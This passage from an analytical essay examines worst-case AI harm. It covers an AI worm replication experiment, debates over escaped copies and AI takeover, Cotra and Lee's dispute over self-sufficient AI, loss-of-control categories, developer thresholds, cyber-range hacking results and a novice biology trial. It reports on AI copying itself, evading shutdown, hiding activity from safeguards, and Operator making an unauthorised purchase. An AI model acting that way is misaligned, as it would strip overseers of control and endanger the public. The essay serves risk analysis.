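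They then placed an AI worm on a sealed network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not reliably combine them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that notes left by earlier copies helped later ones. Small models succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time in the first generation and up to 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

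Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had built the experiment to succeed. They launched the agents with their own software, told them to spread, and left the target machines open. For H, the open machines matter more than the instruction to spread, because they removed one of the hardest steps, whereas H already assumes a determined attempt. Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound, as Saxton notes, and write that a full rogue replicator does not yet exist.

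They expect the number of devices infected by the AI worm to double every few days. If it doubled every four days, one infected device could lead to 2 million in about 12 weeks. The number infected by Slammer, a 2003 worm, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, so defenders would have far more time to respond to the AI worm. But at the four-day rate, they would still have to clear about 70% of the infected devices every week to keep the number from growing.

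In Zhou and Freeman's test, no human defenders hunted the copies, so it provides little evidence about r. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a scenario in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down an agent's services to reclaim computing power. This comes closer to testing survival, but a scheduled shutdown is a much weaker threat than a security team that learns from each copy it finds.

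### Whether replication in the wild is a point of no return

The CeSIA essay argues that a model that could earn enough to support itself, adapt and avoid shutdown would probably be impossible to remove. Rebooting every large cloud provider would not be enough, because copies could survive on private computers or people could download the model and start it again. Governments also could not keep the internet switched off, because food deliveries depend on it. Copies that resisted shutdown would survive more often, so the population might become harder to control over time even if nobody designed it that way. The author puts the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% if AI reaches this stage, but expects early versions to be clumsy and perhaps possible to stop.

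A critic on the forum where the essay appeared replied that escaped AI copies of roughly human-level ability would spend much of their effort hiding. They would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories despite having far less computing power, and spending more money would make them easier to find. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other AI systems sensitive work, including AI research. The critic thinks AI subverting important institutions from within is a greater danger than AI replicating itself, but agrees that replication by superintelligent systems would be terrible.

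*Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a personal essay by an Anthropic researcher, likewise treats sabotage as a major danger from AI below superintelligence. A system inside a laboratory or government already has access that an escaped copy would have to steal. It also doesn't have to hide its existence, only what it is doing.

The critic's point about resources is strong. Even if replicating agents made $400 million a year from fraud, that would be only about a hundredth of Anthropic's recent annual spending on computing and infrastructure. The agents could reduce this disadvantage by stealing better models or waiting for someone to release them, but the laboratories' newest systems would normally still be ahead.

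A replicating AI doesn't have to be the most advanced AI to be hard to remove, however. Another participant in the discussion compared it to insurgent groups and criminal hacker networks, which governments have often contained without eliminating. They did not expect escaped copies to match a large company's computing power or to cause a massive disaster by replication alone. People also might not try very hard to remove the copies if most of them quietly did paid work and caused no obvious harm.

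The two sides also disagree about whether escaped copies would undermine a government slowdown of AI development. The critic argues that a world able to restrain its largest laboratories could easily restrict escaped copies too. Others reply that known companies are much easier to inspect than hidden copies, and one offered a rough guess that powerful escaped AI might make a slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The concern is reasonable, because copies that could never catch up with an active laboratory might catch up with one that had stopped development.

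### How much replication adds to the worst case

Replication gives an AI more attempts, more time, and some protection against shutdown. These advantages could greatly increase losses from fraud or attacks on poorly defended computers, but they don't give the AI skills that all its copies lack.

Hiding also makes it harder to use a very capable model. Nolan reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. A model small enough for household devices is harder to find but much weaker. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports Zhou and Freeman's calculation that 2 million hijacked devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies. Together, the copies would produce about as much output as 40 H100s, a common type of data-centre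 chip. Renting 40 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost only $80 an hour.

Replication would thus give a criminal with money little extra computing power, though it would make the operation harder to shut down. Criminals can also get much of the benefit of AI agents while staying in charge, as with the network of hijacked computers that ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes. Replication could make a much larger difference to a misaligned system with no money or computers of its own, because it might otherwise have no lasting access to computing power.

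Replication alone probably adds little to the worst death toll that present models could cause, and more to the worst financial loss. Replication will matter more if models that can run on ordinary computers become much more capable, because people could then lose the ability to shut down systems that are dangerous in other ways. Even those systems would need people to generate electricity and replace worn-out machines.

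## AI that no longer needs human labour

Copies of an AI that hide on rented or stolen computers still depend on people to keep the electricity running. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a test for AI that no longer has this dependence. AI systems pass if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra calls systems that pass, together with the chips, factories and robots that support them, a self-sufficient AI population.

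Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and studies whether AI could take over the world, wanted a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which some people think already exists. Her milestone, AI that no longer needs human labour, depends on access as well as capability. A model that knew how to run a power station would not meet it if people hadn't given it the robots to do so. Cotra sees this as an advantage because it exposes a real disagreement about the future. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can, and some people may doubt that.

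### What self-sufficiency would take

An AI running on today's hardware would first need robots to maintain its power stations, transmission lines and data centres, and to replace whatever wore out. It could fit some extra copies of itself on the same chips by improving its software. To make more copies than that, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. The machines that etch the most advanced chips have about 100,000 parts each and come almost entirely from one Dutch company, ASML.

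To grow indefinitely, the AI would also have to find new materials as mines ran out, cope with heat and pollution from its own factories, and protect itself from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this would take new science. She thinks the AI might eventually run on microscopic machines that resemble bacteria and copy themselves within hours.

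A supply chain that runs without human labour can fail at a single step. If it contains 1,000 independent tasks and the AI has a 99.9% chance of mastering each, its chance of mastering them all is about 37%. Spare parts would help, because the AI could survive years of failing at a task if it succeeded before the spares ran out.

### Whether an AI would need it before causing extinction

Cotra argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would destroy themselves too. The argument is sound for an AI that wants to keep running, and most long-term goals would give it a reason to. But it depends on the AI's motives, which H leaves out, and an AI could be able to kill everyone without being able to survive afterwards.

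Some attackers would care little whether their AI survived the attack. An example is a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader preached a coming apocalypse and whose members killed more than a dozen people by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A misaligned AI might also have a goal that it could complete once, with no need to survive afterwards. Even then, an AI that shut down along with the power grid could not hunt for survivors, which is the practical problem RAND's researchers raised. That problem matters less if the method of attack keeps killing without the AI.

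An AI that wanted to survive could still make a mistake. It might start a war that it expected to stay small, or wrongly believe that it was self-sufficient. Nobody can run Cotra's test without killing everyone, so an AI might not discover that it could not make some essential chemical until the people who produced that chemical were dead. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are.

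AI systems might also rule people instead of replacing them. Cotra thinks they could plausibly take over the world and stay firmly in control while people still did key physical jobs. They would then have a decisive strategic advantage without being self-sufficient. Their dependence would give them a reason to keep alive their workers and the people who supply those workers, but not necessarily anyone else. If they needed 50 million workers, and each worker needed nine other people to supply food, medicine and so on, that would be 500 million people, or about 6% of humanity. Measured in deaths, H could therefore get close to its maximum while AI still depended on human labour.

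### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and might happen within five. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

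Lee bases his forecast largely on watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee is not sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, the human labour needed to look after the robots, and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but the company will need years to build enough to replace most taxis.

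Cotra and Lee agree that present humanoid robots are not very useful but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack even the sensors to collect training data about touch. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Lee later conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

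His objection about repair is harder to get around. A human body can work for decades and heals after small injuries, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. A simple model shows why this matters. Let L be the number of years a robot works before it wears out, and w the robot-years of labour it takes to build one, including its share of the mining, power and chip production. Then

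successors per robot = L / w

If building one robot takes two years of robot labour, robots that last six years can triple their number in each generation, but robots that last one year cannot replace themselves. A short working life could therefore stop an AI population from surviving without people, though it would not stop a company from selling robots, because people would do the rest of the work.

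Cotra asked whether Lee would accept a forecast based on production figures once everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough. Lee said that costs fall fairly predictably after mass production starts, but that reliability is not predictable. Ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first fully capable humanoid and 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

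They also discussed tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know how to keep a particular machine running. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on that knowledge, because chips are scarce and automating their production would be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee doubted the first point, since chip factories have probably automated most routine work already. Collier pointed out that companies have less incentive to automate many upstream industries. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once.

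Lee and Cotra were closer on a weaker milestone, in which AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do what it tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. He expects it to take tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee's estimate is higher because the work is spread across so many places. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%. If 100,000 such sites each needed one person at all times, and people worked 40 hours a week, the AI would need about 420,000 workers, however little each of them did.

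AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work until they had small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee thinks enough intelligent AI would probably find a way, but that it might take decades. He compared the problem to building a real bird, with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch, which nobody can do despite more than a century of aeroplanes. This disagreement, like the nanotechnology dispute, depends on how much a superintelligence could shorten the experiments, which is unknown.

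### Humanoid robots in 2026

Both of them named the number and quality of humanoid robots as a sign to watch. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that companies shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which is nearly the same rate of growth.

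The exact number of humanoid robots shipped is uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) mentions one count of more than 22,000 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a higher figure from a Chinese industry group that did not disclose its method. Some counts may include robots that customers have not yet accepted, but that would explain little of the gap, since Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and recorded 5,215 as sold.

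If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach 10 million a year in 2030. Denain and Rivière consider the trend a poor guide, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They also note that a humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, and that the world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At a steady 10 million a year, it would take another decade to make Lee's 100 million. Denain and Rivière's estimates assume that people run the factories, so they leave out the possibility Cotra takes most seriously, in which superintelligent AI directs the work and robots build more robots.

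The robots' abilities have improved less clearly than their numbers. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla attributed the delay to hands, durability and AI, which supports Lee on the body and Cotra on the software. A month earlier, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported a roughly tenfold rise in production and trouble making the robots reliably. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), Chinese industry executives say the machines struggle when a task departs from their programmed routine. Even separating two pieces of cloth is difficult, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), because too much force distorts the fabric and too little fails to grip it.

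Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if they were not amazing. By that measure, the first half of 2026 is some evidence against him. But he also wanted to see cheap robots that seldom break, and Tesla's difficulties suggest that durability is still a serious problem.

### AI production supremacy

In a later post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation that any industry might reach. Y is what people and AI produce together, Y_AI is what AI would produce if all the people left, and Y_H is what people would produce without AI.

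| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Y_AI is above zero | Farm machinery falls short, since nothing would grow without farmers |
| Parity | Y_AI is above Y_H | Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Y_AI is above Y | In chess, a human partner only gets in the computer's way |

She applies these levels to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. An AI can be adequate at production without being fully self-sufficient. If it could make a few chips a year, it would be adequate, but its population would shrink if old chips failed faster than it could replace them.

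Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than current ones do, so automating production would then mostly require building enough robots. METR's finding that AI has sped up work at Anthropic does not show adequacy, because it compares people who have AI with people who don't and does not estimate what the AI would achieve without any people.

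At production supremacy, AI and robots would mine, build, repair and invent better without people's help. Cotra reasons that they would then also win almost any physical contest with a measurable result, including a war, so every country would rely entirely on an automated military. AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to. The argument is weakest in assuming that countries would do whatever is most productive. A government could accept a less effective army to keep people in charge of it, though that would be a hard choice if a rival had not done the same.

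### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that people cannot stop or correct an AI system, or can do so only at great cost. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what other writers mean by it. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then proposed three categories:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator once bought something without permission when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
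- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and people eventually pull the systems offline while it resists.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, so Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control. They set the lower boundary at a cost of about $1.4 billion, based on the US government's threshold for a cyberattack of national importance.

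The cost of a harm is convenient to measure but a poor guide to whether people can correct it. If an AI agent had caused the CrowdStrike outage, the outage would count as bounded loss of control by cost alone, even though the company quickly withdrew the update. Stix and colleagues wanted to measure severity and persistence separately, but for lack of data they used the same cost estimate for both. Their graph therefore cannot show a low-cost harm that is permanent or a very costly one that is brief. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, so permanent AI rule over living people has no clear place in their scheme.

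Their definition of persistence is more useful than the way they measured it. It covers both how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and how hard it is to stop the harm it has already started. Either can be hard without the other. People might switch off an AI within an hour of its releasing a pathogen and still face a pandemic, and an AI that nobody can remove may do little damage for years.

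### When correction stops being possible

Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when control was lost. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, also expect the loss to be gradual, and divide it into five levels of severity. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma says people can still intervene at the third level, even if several warning signs appear together. At the fourth, the system may be hiding what it does and working against its safeguards, and people start to lose the ability to reverse course. The levels are a forecast, and no AI system has yet gone through all five.

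People could lose control of an AI without any deception if the cost of switching it off rose along with the danger. Suppose a shutdown would cost $2 trillion, and officials see a 1% chance of a $100 trillion disaster if they leave the AI running. The expected loss is $1 trillion, so they leave it on. Five years later the chance has risen to 5%, and the expected loss to $5 trillion. But hospitals, banks and power companies now rely on the AI so heavily that a shutdown would cost $8 trillion. The officials leave it on again, even though the danger has grown fivefold.

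A particular harm, on the other hand, can have a fairly definite point of no return, such as the day a disease spreads beyond the last place where doctors could have contained it. That point doesn't depend on whether robots can run a mine, so it could come while AI systems still needed people for all physical work.

People could also lose control of the AI itself before it became self-sufficient. Workers who keep an AI running can in theory stop it by refusing to work, but rulers have often depended on people who could not refuse. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people did most of the work and made up nearly nine-tenths of the population by the late 1780s. Slavery lasted there for more than a century before the revolt of 1791 led to its end. An AI that could watch every worker might make such a revolt harder to organise.

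Refusal also becomes less effective as the number of necessary workers falls. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep AI running. If they all refused to work, an AI would need the cooperation of whole countries to replace them. If it needed only 1,000 workers, it would have to bribe, persuade or threaten just one in every 8 million people.

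## What tests show present models could do in cyberattack and biology

AI that could do without human workers is still a forecast, but researchers can test today's models for more immediate dangers. They have focused on whether models can break into computer networks or help people make biological weapons. The results matter to AI companies because several have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of skill in these fields.

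### How developers turn a curve into steps

Even if H rises smoothly, a developer can't redesign its security after every small improvement, so it chooses a few levels of capability in advance and decides what it will do when a model reaches each one. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such promises "if-then commitments". If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model until they are ready.

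OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, both refer to the same amount of harm: death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model makes existing routes to such harm significantly easier, while a Critical model could open a route with no precedent. Models at both levels need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

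A model rated High for hacking removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. It could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or it could devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given a broad goal.

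Anthropic's two biology thresholds also cover chemical weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons, and its 2025 wording was about people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. A model that crosses it therefore mainly increases the number of people who could cause a known kind of disaster. The higher threshold concerns help with new weapons, and its 2025 wording was about state programmes that already employ experts. A model that crosses it could raise the worst harm that even experts could achieve.

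Legislators have set much lower thresholds for disaster than OpenAI did. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a slightly different definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

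| Threshold | People killed or seriously hurt | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Karnofsky's proposal | No number | More than $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on likelihood |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Karnofsky gives two damage figures because he also considers probability. A capability qualifies if it brings a "substantial" likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a "nontrivial" likelihood of more than $100 billion. These are in effect two values of H for two values of p, although he does not quantify either likelihood.

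American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $13 million. At that rate, 50 deaths come to $650 million, so SB 53's thresholds for deaths and property damage are roughly equivalent, and $100 billion corresponds to about 7,700 deaths. The CrowdStrike outage cost several times SB 53's $1 billion threshold, though much of that was lost business, which might not count as property damage. NotPetya would roughly have met Karnofsky's lower figure. So the laws cover disasters of a size that countries have already recovered from. That is sensible for SB 53, which bans no models and only makes large developers publish how they assess and manage such risks, though the same threshold would be a poor trigger for stopping AI development.

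### How loosely the levels are tied to harm

Karnofsky points out that companies published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He does not blame them much, since if they had spent years on research first, they would have had no policy while AI improved. But without that explanation, outsiders cannot check why a threshold was set where it was. His own figures have a similar weakness. He describes the research behind them as exploratory, and none of it had yet produced an in-depth public report.

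A second problem is that companies mostly test for something easier than the capability they worry about. A model might answer exam questions about pathogens, for instance, and still be far from able to guide an amateur through making a weapon. It is reassuring when a model fails such an exam, but models now pass, and that reveals very little about whether they could guide the amateur.

Karnofsky's remedy is the "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could run in practice. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a catastrophe, but no practical test could show this, so he thinks developers should act as if the danger were real.

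He also leaves out capabilities whose harm would shrink once people reacted. An AI that was very good at fraud might cause a bad year for banks, but they would then spend more on detection, perhaps with the same AI, before the losses became enormous. In H, the defences d change during the time t. A capability threshold includes neither d nor t, which is the main reason it is such a poor guide to the amount of damage.

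### Simulated company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into on its own. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to The Decoder, the attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

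In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step hacking test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. The newer version also became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. Even if it was real, a small improvement could explain it. If a task has 32 independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from about 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the chance of completing them all from 30% to 60%.

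AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a way into earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a weakness that the designers did not know about.

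AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Three OpenAI models had tried it:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Designing a network is a different task from breaking into one, so the five months AISI spent building the range are a poor comparison for that run, though some news stories compared the two.

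AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models worked. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its ranges before. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer. The National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

Some conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach more internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. AISI plans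 to test the two stages separately next time, one starting outside the network and one starting inside.

AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks, so the results say little about what an ordinary customer could do.

Those safeguards have improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with Astra, a persistent attacker has a fair chance of getting an answer. If an attacker tried five such requests and the outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed about 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with Sol. Getting one answer is not the same as completing an attack, and OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts.

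### Whether harm jumped too

The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100% between two successive models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and rated it High. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. According to Thesis9, AISI considers its own results to support that rating.

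The underlying ability probably changed less abruptly. A model that fails a dozen times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 22%, and one that succeeds a dozen times in a row could have a rate as low as 78%. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. A nearly complete attack also earns no credit on the range.

Tests of separate skills show a smaller difference. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and Sol 94%, while on finding and exploiting software flaws Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. In an attack where every step must succeed, these modest gains would compound into a much larger one. The real difference in skill may also be larger than these scores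 suggest, because the tests can't measure ability beyond 100%.

A sudden rise in success on a range also doesn't necessarily mean a sudden rise in H. Zero Energy is one imaginary company, and the theft of its research might cost it a few million dollars or ruin it. AISI's result doesn't include a damage figure. To cause losses on the scale of NotPetya, an attacker would have to hit a great many companies, or one that many others depend on. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, since a thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford. It is much less clear how many of those runs would succeed against networks that have different weaknesses and people defending them.

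A live security team could change the outcome a great deal. Suppose it has a 5% chance in every hour of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. An attack that takes T hours then goes unnoticed with probability

0.95^T

At the median times on Zero Energy, this is 11% for GPT-6 Astra and 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The 5% is invented, but the comparison shows why speed matters. The two models look equally successful on an undefended range, where the newer one only looks cheaper, but the newer one might succeed four times as often in a defended network.

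That calculation assumes both models are equally likely to be noticed in any given hour. Irregular's results give some support for this for Sol and Astra. Astra scored 52% on evasion challenges and Sol 51%, so the large gain in breaking in came with almost no gain in staying hidden. AISI's ranges would not reveal such a weakness because, as AISI acknowledged in July, they lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. A model that had to avoid detection would probably also be slower, which would make even the 45% too high.

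Irregular and AISI can both be right about how well-protected a target GPT-6 Astra can beat, even though they seem to disagree, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network, and the model beat it every time. A company that follows most good practice is hardened compared with the small network in The Last Ones, but not compared with a military one. OpenAI's definition of Critical also depends on the word, so a model's official level can depend on how strictly someone interprets it.

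There is therefore good evidence that the worst harm an AI system could do to a moderately protected company with no one monitoring for attacks rose sharply in 2026. The tests show much less about the harm it could do to a bank with a security team on duty all night.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range, because nobody can safely let a model try to make a dangerous virus. Developers long relied on written tests, and models do extremely well on them. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems in the experts' own specialities. In a small exercise that Anthropic reported the same year, people without relevant expertise wrote plans on paper, and they scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet.

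Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such scores carry over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless gene therapy virus. Those judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

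The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

AI did help with some tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

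Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a tenfold uplift from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence that they gave no uplift.

The trial could have been much more conclusive if the core tasks had been easier. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish them. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and superforecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

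Hong and colleagues suggest that models that outscore virologists helped beginners so little because beginners, unlike experts, may not recognise a wrong answer or ask a better question. The models often made mistakes in one task that required analysing DNA. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and the heaviest users did no better than the rest at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Much of what the beginners lacked was manual skill, and watching someone do the work is a good way to learn it.

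The five successes without AI imply a baseline of about 1 in 15 for an untrained person with a browser, at least under these conditions. With p at 5%, these tasks were already within a novice's reach without AI. However, the conditions were very favourable. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, one of the tasks was simpler than its real counterpart, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the successful participants could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone.

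They also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, which it probably understates. Someone determined to do harm might practise with AI for months instead of four hours, or have a biology degree. The models have also changed a great deal since the summer of 2025.

Anthropic's decisions reflect that progress. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower biology threshold, for known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance.

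The judgement about the lower threshold is consistent with the trial. A company that treats a model as dangerous takes precautions before it has proof, and the trial could not rule out a moderate uplift even for much older models. The trial tested novices, so it could not show whether a model meets the higher threshold, which is about help for experts.

### Which way each test may err

Some of these conditions make real harm look easier than it is, and others make it look harder.

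| Test | Condition | Likely error in the estimate of H |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Nobody watches for intruders | Too high |
| Network | The model starts with extra access | Too high |
| Network | Few computers and no real users | Either |
| Network | No internet and a limited budget | Too low |
| Laboratory | Researchers supply the building, equipment and materials | Too high |
| Laboratory | Separate tasks instead of one project | Too high |
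| Laboratory | Users know little biology and have had little practice with AI | Too low for skilled users |
| Laboratory | Models date from mid-2025 | Too low for 2026 |

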